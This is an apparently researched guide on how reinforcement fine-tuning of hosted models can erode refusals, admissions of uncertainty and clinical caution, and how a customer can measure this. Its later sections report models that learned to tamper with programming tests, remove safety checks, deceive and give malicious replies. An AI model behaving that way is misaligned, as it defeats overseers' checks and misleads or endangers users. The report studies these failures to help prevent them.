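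A small amount of safety data repaired much of the damage. Adding 50 examples of careful reasoning about harmful requests to the roughly 1,000 problems used for s1.1-7B, then training it again, cut its attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 80.2% to 4.9% with no loss of reasoning ability. Excuses still appeared in the reasoning behind about 37% of its safe answers, but the model refused anyway. On the disguised requests of WildJailbreak, the rate fell from 90.7% to 19.7%. A Llama model treated the same way went from 94.1% to 24.6% on WildJailbreak, while a published method that uses all 1,000 safety examples reached 21.4%. The additional examples of plain harmful requests therefore gave little extra protection against disguised ones.

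Safety examples helped less in the earlier work on GPT-3.5 Turbo. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 refusals of harmful requests into the Alpaca data, the harmfulness rate after tuning was 19.7%, compared with 31.8% without them. With 1,000 refusals it was 22.1%, four times the rate of the untuned model.

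## When does the reward itself wear away caution?

The insurer's training prompts contain no harmful requests, so tuning on claim letters can weaken refusals only as a side effect. It can discourage the model from admitting uncertainty more directly, because some letters are too vague to classify and the best reply is that the model can't tell. If the grader returns 1 for the category in the insurer's records and 0 for anything else, that reply always scores 0.

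### Why guessing beats declining

Suppose a letter is so vague that the model's guess is right one time in ten. Guessing then earns 0.1 on average and declining earns 0. GRPO turns this small difference into a steady push, because it scores each answer against the rest of its group. Take a group of ten answers with seven guesses, one of them right, and three replies that the model can't tell. The mean score is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, which gives these advantages:

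| Reply | Number | Score | Advantage of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right guess | 1 | 1 | +3 | +3 |
| Wrong guess | 6 | 0 | −0.33 | −2 |
| "I cannot tell" | 3 | 0 | −0.33 | −1 |

Training makes the one right guess more likely and the other nine answers less likely. If the letter contained a clue the model had overlooked, this could teach it to classify better. Without a clue, the model can't tell right guesses from wrong ones, so only the net effect carries over to the next vague letter, which is +1 for guessing and −1 for declining.

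Seven such guesses all miss 48% of the time, and GRPO then changes nothing because every score is 0. In the other 52% of groups, it makes declining less likely. It never makes declining more likely, because declining scores 0, which can't exceed the group's mean. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which here more than triples the push against declining, from −0.1 to −0.33 per answer. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) notes that this rescaling is less common in reinforcement learning than subtracting the mean.

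A different scoring rule changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs c points and declining earns d, a guess with probability p of being right pays better than declining when

$$p - (1-p)\,c > d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c+d}{1+c}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns one point. If there is no penalty for a wrong answer (c = 0) and no reward for declining (d = 0), guessing earns more on average than declining whenever the model has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses a full point and declining still earns nothing, guessing is better only when that chance is above 50%. If wrong answers lose nothing but declining earns 0.3, the threshold is 30%.

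### Mathematics problems with no answer

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) found this effect on mathematics problems in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They tuned four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights on about 40,000 competition problems, each ending with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A right answer earned 1, while a wrong answer or an "I don't know" earned 0. They used PPO, an older algorithm that compares an answer's reward with a second model's prediction instead of with the rewards of a group of answers. Like GRPO, PPO makes declining less likely, because the reward of 0 falls below the prediction whenever the model sometimes succeeds.

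To test the result, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition problems so that they had no answer, for example by deleting a fact, making a condition vague or removing the question. In one altered problem, someone erases a number from a run of consecutive whole numbers, and the problem gives the average of the rest but not where the run starts. A model tuned in the standard way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

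The tests used 246 of these problems that people had checked, 600 unanswerable word problems from another collection, and 1,032 factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all the aliens are. Song and colleagues report how often each model replied "I don't know". They call this the refusal rate, but it doesn't measure refusals of harmful requests. The rate fell for every model on every set, in the worst cases by more than 80% of its starting value. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems before tuning and 8% afterwards. Most of the models seldom declined even before tuning, so some of the large relative falls amount to only a few percentage points. After tuning, the models declined fewer than 10% of questions in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test set.

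The repair was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. This table shows the results of standard tuning and of tuning with the mixture, in per cent:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems declined | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 79 |
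| Unanswerable factual questions declined | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 16 → 35 | 1 → 70 |
| GSM8K solved | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 | 80 → 80 | 83 → 79 |
| MATH500 solved | 70 → 70 | 72 → 72 | 70 → 70 | 43 → 40 |
| AMC 2023 solved | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 57 → 47 | 15 → 12 |

Three of the four models learned to decline but lost up to 5 points on school arithmetic and up to 8 on the AMC, a competition test with 40 questions. The smallest model hardly learned to decline and lost 10 points on the AMC, so some of these losses may be noise.

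The scoring rule could explain part of the loss in accuracy. If one training problem in ten has no answer and the model can't tell which, declining earns 0.1 on average and answering earns 0.9 times the chance of being right. Declining therefore earns more on any problem the model solves less than one time in nine. Faulty rewrites could add to the effect. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewrites and judged about 13% unsuccessful, so training probably rewarded some refusals on problems that did have an answer.

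The proportion of unanswerable problems matters too. A 1% share had little effect on any of the models, while 30% made even the smallest one decline about 90% of the time. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

Song and colleagues conclude that the repaired models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, since training on mathematics also changed their replies to factual questions. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they tested answerable questions only in mathematics. A model that declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions might also decline many that have answers. They also didn't compare against supervised fine-tuning. Imitating worked solutions to 40,000 problems could teach a model to answer everything too, because none of the examples would show it declining.

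### Fewer questions before acting

Caution can also mean gathering information before acting. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) studies this with simulated medical tasks. In one, the model handles refill requests for either a common type of blood-pressure drug or an anti-inflammatory. It starts with an incomplete case and can ask about 12 findings, such as declining kidney function, before it approves, changes, denies or escalates the request. The score is the value of that decision, given the patient's actual risk, minus 0.03 for each question. A decision worth 0.90 after three questions scores 0.81.

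They used SFT with LoRA to teach a 4-billion-weight medical model from 800 example dialogues that demonstrated careful questioning. They then continued with GRPO on simulated cases, using the final score as the only reward. These are the results on 60 new cases, seven of them high-risk:

| | Average score, all cases | Average score, high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
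| After SFT | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| After SFT, then GRPO | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |

SFT made the model ask more questions and do slightly better on dangerous cases, but lowered its average score. GRPO reversed all three changes and left the model worse on dangerous cases than it had been before any tuning.

The average score rose by 0.113 even though scores fell on the dangerous cases, because those cases are rare. The seven dangerous cases out of 60 lost an average of 0.163 each, which lowered the overall average by only 0.019, while the other 53 gained about 0.15 each. Asking fewer questions accounts for only 0.045 of the rise, so GRPO must also have improved decisions in ordinary cases.

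The refill experiment is a single run with seven high-risk cases, and the researchers chose the value of each decision by hand. GRPO also reduced questioning in their two other tasks, but the effect on the patients most at risk varied. In a task on chest and abdominal pain, which they ran three times, GRPO cut the number of questions from 2.5 to 1.8, although the best possible policy asks 3.9. The high-risk score fell there too, but the test had only two such cases. In a task on doses of blood thinners, questions fell from 2.8 to 1.4, yet the score for patients at high risk of clots rose from 0.396 to 0.627 because the model treated patients more aggressively.

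One remedy in the same study was to give extra credit during training for questions whose answers reduce uncertainty about the patient's condition. The credit is the reduction in entropy, measured in nats, multiplied by a weight λ. In the dosing task, a useful question removed about 0.33 nats, so the credit exceeds the 0.03 penalty for asking once λ is above about 0.09. The results are consistent with this threshold. The model asked 1.2 questions per case with λ at 0.03, 2.7 at 0.1 and 4.1 at 0.2, compared with 2.8 for the best possible policy. In the refill task, however, the credit only delayed the decline. The high-risk score was still 0.205 early in training but ended at 0.043.

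A model learns caution from SFT only if the examples contain it. When Murphy and Saenz removed 70% of the high-risk examples from the SFT data for the pain task, the tuned model averaged 0.337 overall and −0.285 on high-risk cases. GRPO with credit for useful questions raised the high-risk score to 0.092 but made the model much less likely to find the best course of action for those patients. Before GRPO, at least one of 12 attempts came close to the best possible score on every high-risk case. Afterwards, this happened on only 14% of them. With all the high-risk examples removed, the SFT model never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement would have had no such choice to reward.

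### Behaviour the reward ignores and behaviour it penalises

These results are compatible with the studies in which reinforcement left other abilities almost untouched. Training has no direct pressure to change a behaviour that doesn't affect the grader's score, but it removes one that lowers the score on the training prompts. In that case, the covariance that Cho and colleagues describe between success and caution is negative. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) showed the same effect for refusals, which training removes when the grader rewards harmful answers.

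A grader can penalise something its owner never meant it to measure. Suppose the insurer's grader uses a simple program to read the category from each reply, and the program occasionally misreads a courteous reply but never a curt one. In a group of ten correct replies, half of them courteous, the grader might pass nine and fail one of the courteous ones. Each passing reply gets an advantage of +0.33 and the failed reply gets −3. The advantages add up to −1.67 for the courteous replies and +1.67 for the curt ones, so a single misreading pushes the model towards curt replies.

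Training on the model's own answers helps to preserve behaviour that the grader ignores, but it weakens behaviour that the grader penalises. Each time the model is penalised for declining to guess, training makes it less likely to decline again. Song and colleagues' standard runs contained neither factual questions nor deliberately unanswerable problems, yet the models became less willing to admit ignorance on both.

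### When the grader rewards wrong answers

A grader that rewards bad conduct in one field can also change behaviour that it never scores. The earliest evidence of this spread came from SFT. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o, tuned on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers, gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then tested whether reinforcement could also produce it.

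The researchers trained o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering, separately in four fields (code, health, law and car maintenance). In each field, one grader rewarded inaccurate answers and another rewarded accurate ones. They then asked the models 44 questions outside the training tasks, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and counted replies that showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Models rewarded for inaccurate answers gave more such replies as training went on, and in many of the fields the rate became substantial. The models also became less coherent, so the researchers reported results for the latest version with less than 5% incoherent replies.

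SFT shows a model the full text of thousands of bad answers, while a grader returns only a score, so the wider misbehaviour during reinforcement fine-tuning had to come from something already in the model. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that rewarding wrong answers strengthens the characters likely to give them, along with their other habits. Such roles, including a "bad boy" persona, sometimes appeared in the misaligned models' reasoning.

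They found further support in the internal activity of GPT-4o after SFT on wrong answers. One pattern, strongest on text quoting morally dubious characters, distinguished the misaligned models from the others. Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o caused misaligned replies, and weakening it in the tuned models reduced them.

Wang and colleagues repeated both experiments on versions of the models that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. After SFT, these versions were about as misaligned as the ordinary ones, but after reinforcement they were substantially more misaligned. The researchers suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it trains on its own answers. That fits the evidence that reinforcement strengthens what a model already does. However, all the SFT runs used GPT-4o and all the reinforcement runs used o3-mini, so the difference could come from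 the models rather than the training methods.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that the effect of SFT can depend heavily on the model. The study tuned eight open models on the same 13 sets of narrowly bad examples and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour outside the training topic. Its score is the increase in misbehaviour divided by the largest increase possible, so a model that goes from misbehaving 20% of the time to 60% scores 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two newest models. Qwen's near-zero score may be partly due to its unusual architecture, since the LoRA tuning didn't reach some of its components. Because models differ this much, the OpenAI experiments can't show whether SFT or reinforcement spreads misbehaviour further.

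### When the model learns to cheat

Few customers would reward wrong answers on purpose, but many could write a grader that a model can cheat. Wang and colleagues examined a relative of o3-mini that had learned to pass programming tests by tampering with them, because its grader didn't detect this. By the end of training it tried to cheat about 80% of the time, while a model trained with a stricter grader almost never did. Neither model gave a misaligned reply to any of the 44 questions. But the cheating model was more likely to state answers it could have obtained only with tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks when they got in the way of its goal.

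After SFT on 6,000 examples of cheating on tests, GPT-4o too scored zero on the 44 questions and became more deceptive. Unlike the cheating reinforcement model, it also invented more facts about events it couldn't know. This is the closest the OpenAI work comes to testing both methods on the same misconduct, though again on different models.

Later studies disagree about how far cheating spreads. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on some of the company's real coding tasks. According to the blogger Zvi, in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, learning to cheat made the model misaligned more broadly. After ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but not when it worked as an agent. Preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and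 telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable each solved the problem. The last apparently keeps the model from linking the cheating to wider misconduct.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models and a variant of GRPO in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models consistently learned to cheat, but broad misbehaviour did not follow consistently or at high rates. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also produced models that cheated often without becoming broadly misaligned, and the cheating carried over only to tasks similar to those in training. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights in three settings with exploitable rewards. Whether larger models were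 safer or more harmful depended on the setting, as did whether earlier safety training reduced or increased harm.

Most of this evidence suggests that a grader that can be cheated reliably teaches models to cheat, but only sometimes teaches them anything worse. Some of the reassuring results may arise because the tests miss other kinds of misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compared its eight measures with the eight questions that researchers usually ask. Models tuned on insecure code gave no misaligned replies to those questions on average, but their scores for discriminatory answers rose by 18% of the largest possible increase. Models tuned on wrong mathematics also scored zero on the usual questions, but their deception scores rose by 31% of the largest possible increase.

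## What can a customer of a hosted tuning service rely on, and what should be measured?

An insurer that tunes a closed model through a hosted service can't inspect the weights and controls only a few of the settings that mattered in the open-model experiments. As of late 2026, it also has few services to choose from.

### Which models customers can still tune

OpenAI's developer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, offers the method for only one model, o4-mini, a small reasoning model. But OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never tuned a model can't create tuning jobs. Since 2 July, neither can those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. OpenAI will stop taking new jobs from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027. Tuned models also stop working when their base model is shut down. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 23 October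 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its tuned versions, which will remove the only model the service offered for reinforcement fine-tuning.

As of June 2026, Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* offered OpenAI's o4-mini to all of its cloud customers and GPT-5 by invitation. Under Microsoft's June retirement schedule, new customers can tune o4-mini only until 16 October 2026, while existing ones can continue until at least 16 April 2027. After the October cutoff, new customers would be left with GPT-5, which requires an invitation.

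Amazon Web Services opened reinforcement fine-tuning to Bedrock customers in December 2025, starting with Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite, which it still listed in July 2026. The launch announcement, *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025), advertised average accuracy gains of 66% over untuned models. That figure doesn't measure whether tuning reduced the models' other capabilities or safety.

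### What customers can set

The learning rate had a large effect on forgetting in the supervised experiments, and a KL penalty stabilized long reinforcement runs. Hosted customers can adjust the learning rate only indirectly, through a multiplier. OpenAI and Microsoft both accept seven settings for a reinforcement job. Three also apply to SFT: the number of epochs, the batch size and the learning-rate multiplier. The other four control how often the service tests the model, how many samples it uses for testing, how much compute it spends exploring answers, and how hard the model reasons. None of the seven sets a KL penalty, although OpenAI lets customers set one for DPO.

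The learning-rate multiplier scales a rate that the provider chooses. The insurer can halve that rate without knowing what it was, so it can follow the direction of Joshi and colleagues' advice but can't copy their values. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* says that the company tunes with LoRA, but the LoRA rank isn't one of the seven settings either. An insurer considering Amazon's service should find out what it can set there before committing.

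### What the providers check

OpenAI automatically screens the training and test data before a job begins, then tests the trained model in 13 categories of harm, including hate, violence, self-harm and advice on illicit acts. If too many replies in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category failed. In a 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, a user whose supervised model was stuck at this stage mentioned a test called "refusals_v3", so the checks probably measure refusals directly.

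Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar process that covers violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. Microsoft checks the data, then simulates conversations with the tuned model. Customers can't change the thresholds, and Microsoft stores only whether the model is deployable. The 2025 description lists GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, so it doesn't show whether o4-mini and GPT-5 go through the same tests.

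These checks should catch a model that has become badly unsafe. They are less useful for detecting smaller declines, because they compare the tuned model with a threshold rather than with the original model. If the threshold were 90% refusals, a model that fell from 99% to 91% would pass. The categories also don't cover arithmetic, overcaution or whether the model says when it doesn't know an answer. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations as well.

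The insurer's grader gets less scrutiny than its data. Microsoft limits the size, memory and running time of a grader written in Python and blocks its network access. These limits protect the service, but they wouldn't stop a grader from penalising the answer "I cannot tell". Both companies warn that a model may learn to exploit its grader. Microsoft treats a wide gap between average reward on training prompts and on validation prompts as one sign of this.

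OpenAI also tells customers to make tasks hard to guess, for example by splitting broad classes into narrower ones. If the insurer replaced five categories with fifty, a blind guess would earn a reward one time in fifty instead of one in five. Guessing would still earn more on average than declining, which earns nothing.

The worked example in OpenAI's guide handles this better. The model answers questions about a company's security policy with "yes", "no" or "needs review" and adds an explanation. Half the reward depends on matching the reference answer, and half on another model's score for the explanation. When the policy doesn't settle the question, a well-explained "needs review" earns 1. An unsupported "yes" scores 0 for the answer and 0.5 for the explanation, for a total reward of 0.25. The insurer could add a "needs review" category for vague letters.

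### How far the open-model results carry over

The matched comparisons of forgetting under reinforcement and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) all used open models, and the nearest evidence on closed models is less direct. Qi and colleagues measured harmful replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo before and after tuning, but they used SFT. The OpenAI experiments on o3-mini used reinforcement, but they tested for malicious behaviour rather than losses of general ability. A customer who expects reinforcement to preserve a closed model's capabilities and safety is therefore relying on several assumptions.

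Applying these results to a hosted model assumes that size doesn't matter much. The groups that trained models both ways used models of at most 8 billion weights, and Cho and colleagues used models of up to 32 billion. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of o4-mini. Larger open models still forgot under supervised fine-tuning, so size alone is no reason to expect safety.

The length of the run may also affect retention. OpenAI publishes the training metrics of one real job, which had 20 steps. The grader scored about 500 training answers at step 10 (total tokens divided by the average per answer), so the whole job probably involved around 10,000. The job made far fewer updates than the 500 steps in Dash and colleagues' experiment, which should help retention unless each update was much larger.

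OpenAI also doesn't disclose the exact algorithm. It says only that it uses policy-gradient updates, a family that includes GRPO and REINFORCE. In the open experiments, models trained with plain REINFORCE forgot more than those trained with GRPO when the task was instruction following.

The choice of starting model may matter more for refusals than for other behavior. Most of the open models in the direct comparisons answered without long reasoning, while o4-mini and GPT-5 reason first. OpenAI warns that tuning often drastically changes how many reasoning tokens a model uses, and the models that Yong and Bach studied reasoned their way out of refusing. A closed model with stronger safety training might resist that, but the open-model results don't show whether it would.

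### Comparing the model with itself

The insurer can avoid most of these assumptions by testing its own model. The basic design, which Cho and colleagues used, is to give the untuned and tuned models the same prompts and compare their replies. Both models should have the system message, reasoning setting and length limit that the product will use. The same judge should score both sets of replies without knowing which model wrote them.

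The insurer should save the untuned model's replies before tuning starts. Microsoft plans to retire the original o4-mini in October 2026 but let tuned versions run until October 2027, so a customer who waits may have a tuned model and nothing to compare it with. OpenAI stored the results of reinforcement jobs in its Evals product, which it scheduled to close on 30 November 2026, so the prompts and replies are safer in the customer's own files.

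For general abilities, a short list of tests may be enough to choose between runs, since Joshi and colleagues made the same choices with MMLU, MATH and WildGuardTest as with their full set of nine. But those three tests can miss damage in the chosen model. After self-distillation on bar-exam questions, the chosen model hardly dropped on MATH but lost heavily on IFEval, which tests instruction following. IFEval needs no human judge, so it is worth adding. Joshi and colleagues did not check whether the three tests are enough to choose between models tuned by reinforcement with a grader.

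The insurer then needs tests for the kinds of caution that its grader might erode:

- Unanswerable questions. Staff could take clear letters and delete the fact that determines the category. The model should ask for review on the altered letter and still classify the original, because a model that declines everything would otherwise look perfect. Someone should read the altered letters, since some of Song and colleagues' rewrites failed.
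- Borderline harmless requests. A policyholder may ask how burglars usually force a window, or which statements would void a claim. More refusals here would mean that the model had become less useful, even if its safety scores improved.
- Harmful requests in the insurer's own field, such as help with inflating a claim. Some should come with an excuse or a fictional setting, because disguised requests succeeded more often than plain ones in several of the earlier experiments.

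### How many prompts the comparison needs

Microsoft (2026) suggests a baseline of 10 to 100 samples before tuning. That is a reasonable start for checking a grader, but it is too small to detect a moderate loss of refusals. Suppose the untuned model refuses 95% of harmful requests and the tuned one 90%. If each model gets a separate set of prompts, the number needed per model is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

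p₁ is 0.95, p₂ is 0.90 and p̄ is their average, 0.925. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The numerator is about 1.09 and the denominator is 0.0025, so n is about 435 prompts per model. With 100, the insurer would detect the fall only about 27% of the time.

The number rises quickly as the fall gets smaller:

| Before tuning | After tuning | Prompts per model |
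|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 140 |
| 95% | 90% | 435 |
| 95% | 92.5% | 1,470 |
| 90% | 88% | 3,840 |

The last row is more typical of a general-ability test. MMLU has enough questions to detect a two-point loss, but a set of 500 mathematics problems would reliably detect only a fall of about six points or more from 90%. The smallest set in Cho and colleagues' safety tests had 40 prompts, so one changed reply moved the rate by 2.5 points.

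Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces the number. Most harmful requests will get a refusal from both models, and these don't help to tell the models apart. The comparison depends on the prompts where the outcomes differ. Call the share that only the untuned model refuses b, and the share that only the tuned model refuses c. The fall in refusals is b − c, and the requirement becomes

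$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{b+c} + 0.84\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2}\right)^2}{(b-c)^2}$$

All of these cases describe the same fall from 95% to 90%:

| Only the untuned model refuses (b) | Only the tuned model refuses (c) | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 155 |
| 6% | 1% | 220 |
| 8% | 3% | 345 |
| 9.5% | 4.5% | 435 |

The last row assumes the two models' refusals are unrelated, in which case pairing saves nothing. Related models will usually agree more often than that. To estimate the background rate of disagreement, the insurer can send the prompts to the untuned model twice, since sampling alone changes some replies.

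In the second row, 220 prompts would produce about 13 that only the untuned model refused and two that only the tuned model refused. If tuning had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. A person can also read all 15 pairs of replies to catch mistakes by the automatic judge. WildGuardTest has more than enough harmful prompts for this test. WildJailbreak's 210 harmless prompts are barely enough to detect a similar rise in refusals of harmless prompts, and only if the two models are compared prompt by prompt.

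### When a customer can measure KL

If forgetting follows the divergence on the trained task, the insurer could in principle watch for damage using claim letters alone. It would sample N answers from the untuned model and compare how probable each model finds them:

$$KL(\text{initial}\,\|\,\text{trained}) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\log \pi_0(y_i|x_i) - \log \pi(y_i|x_i)\big)$$

Measuring the divergence requires an interface that reports the probability the tuned model gives to a text written by another model. An interface that returns probabilities only for the tokens it has just generated isn't enough for long answers. It can be enough if the answer is a single token, such as a category code, and the interface also returns the probabilities of the main alternatives. The insurer can then read both distributions from one call to each model and compute the divergence.

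Hidden reasoning prevents this because a reasoning model's probability for "motor" depends on the reasoning it has just written, so one call gives the probability for only one line of thought. The insurer could ask each model the same question 100 times and compare how often each category appears, but a category that the tuned model never picked would make the estimate infinite unless the insurer adjusted the counts. Merging all the answers with the same category can lower the divergence but not raise it, so the result would miss changes in reasoning or tone. Part of any divergence also comes from the model learning to sort letters, as intended. For a hosted reasoning model, the behavioural tests are a better use of the money.

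### If the tuned model fails the check

The easiest response is to test earlier versions of the model. OpenAI's service saves a version at every validation step but keeps only the three with the highest validation reward, which may not be the ones that best kept their old abilities. Joshi and colleagues warn against selecting on the new task alone. The ranking can also be noisy. In OpenAI's example job, the validation score at step 10 came from 20 answers, so its standard error could be as large as 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

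A customer can get other versions of the model by pausing the job, because OpenAI and Microsoft both create a usable model at that point, after a safety check. The insurer could pause early, run its tests, and resume only if the results were good. An early version may not help if the damage began early, as it did in the aggressive SFT runs.

Changing the training data is the better remedy when the grader caused the problem. If the model has stopped admitting when it doesn't know an answer, the insurer can make about a tenth of the training letters unanswerable, as Song and colleagues did with mathematics problems, and then monitor the model's accuracy on clear letters.

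Lost refusals are harder to repair this way. The small number of safety examples that worked for Yong and Bach were used in supervised training, so their effect in reinforcement training is uncertain. Harmful requests in the training file may also trigger the provider's screening. Microsoft, for example, stops a job when it finds harmful content above a set severity. Mildly harmful requests from the insurer's own field are less likely to be blocked. The grader must also distinguish the prompts that call for a refusal, which a model grader can do using a label attached to each prompt.

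Microsoft also suggests partial credit for safety, but if the task counts for 80% of the reward and safety for 20%, a correct and unsafe reply earns 0.8, which can still be above the group's average. Multiplying the two scores, which Microsoft's combined graders allow, gives that reply 0. A safety score on claim letters still trains the model only on claim letters.

Lowering the learning rate removed most of the forgetting in SFT. There is less reason to expect the same benefit with reinforcement fine-tuning, because its usual learning rates are already low and there is less evidence about how they affect retention. Each attempt also means paying for another job. Microsoft automatically pauses reinforcement jobs when the cost reaches $5,000, which suggests that some customers spend a good deal on one. Halving the learning-rate multiplier is worth trying if no saved version passes and the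 losses aren't limited to behaviour that the grader penalised.

The insurer can also have its software send only claim letters to the tuned model and everything else to an untuned one. A loss of skill in French or chemistry then matters much less. The insurer still needs to test whether the tuned model refuses harmful requests, because a customer can put one in a letter.
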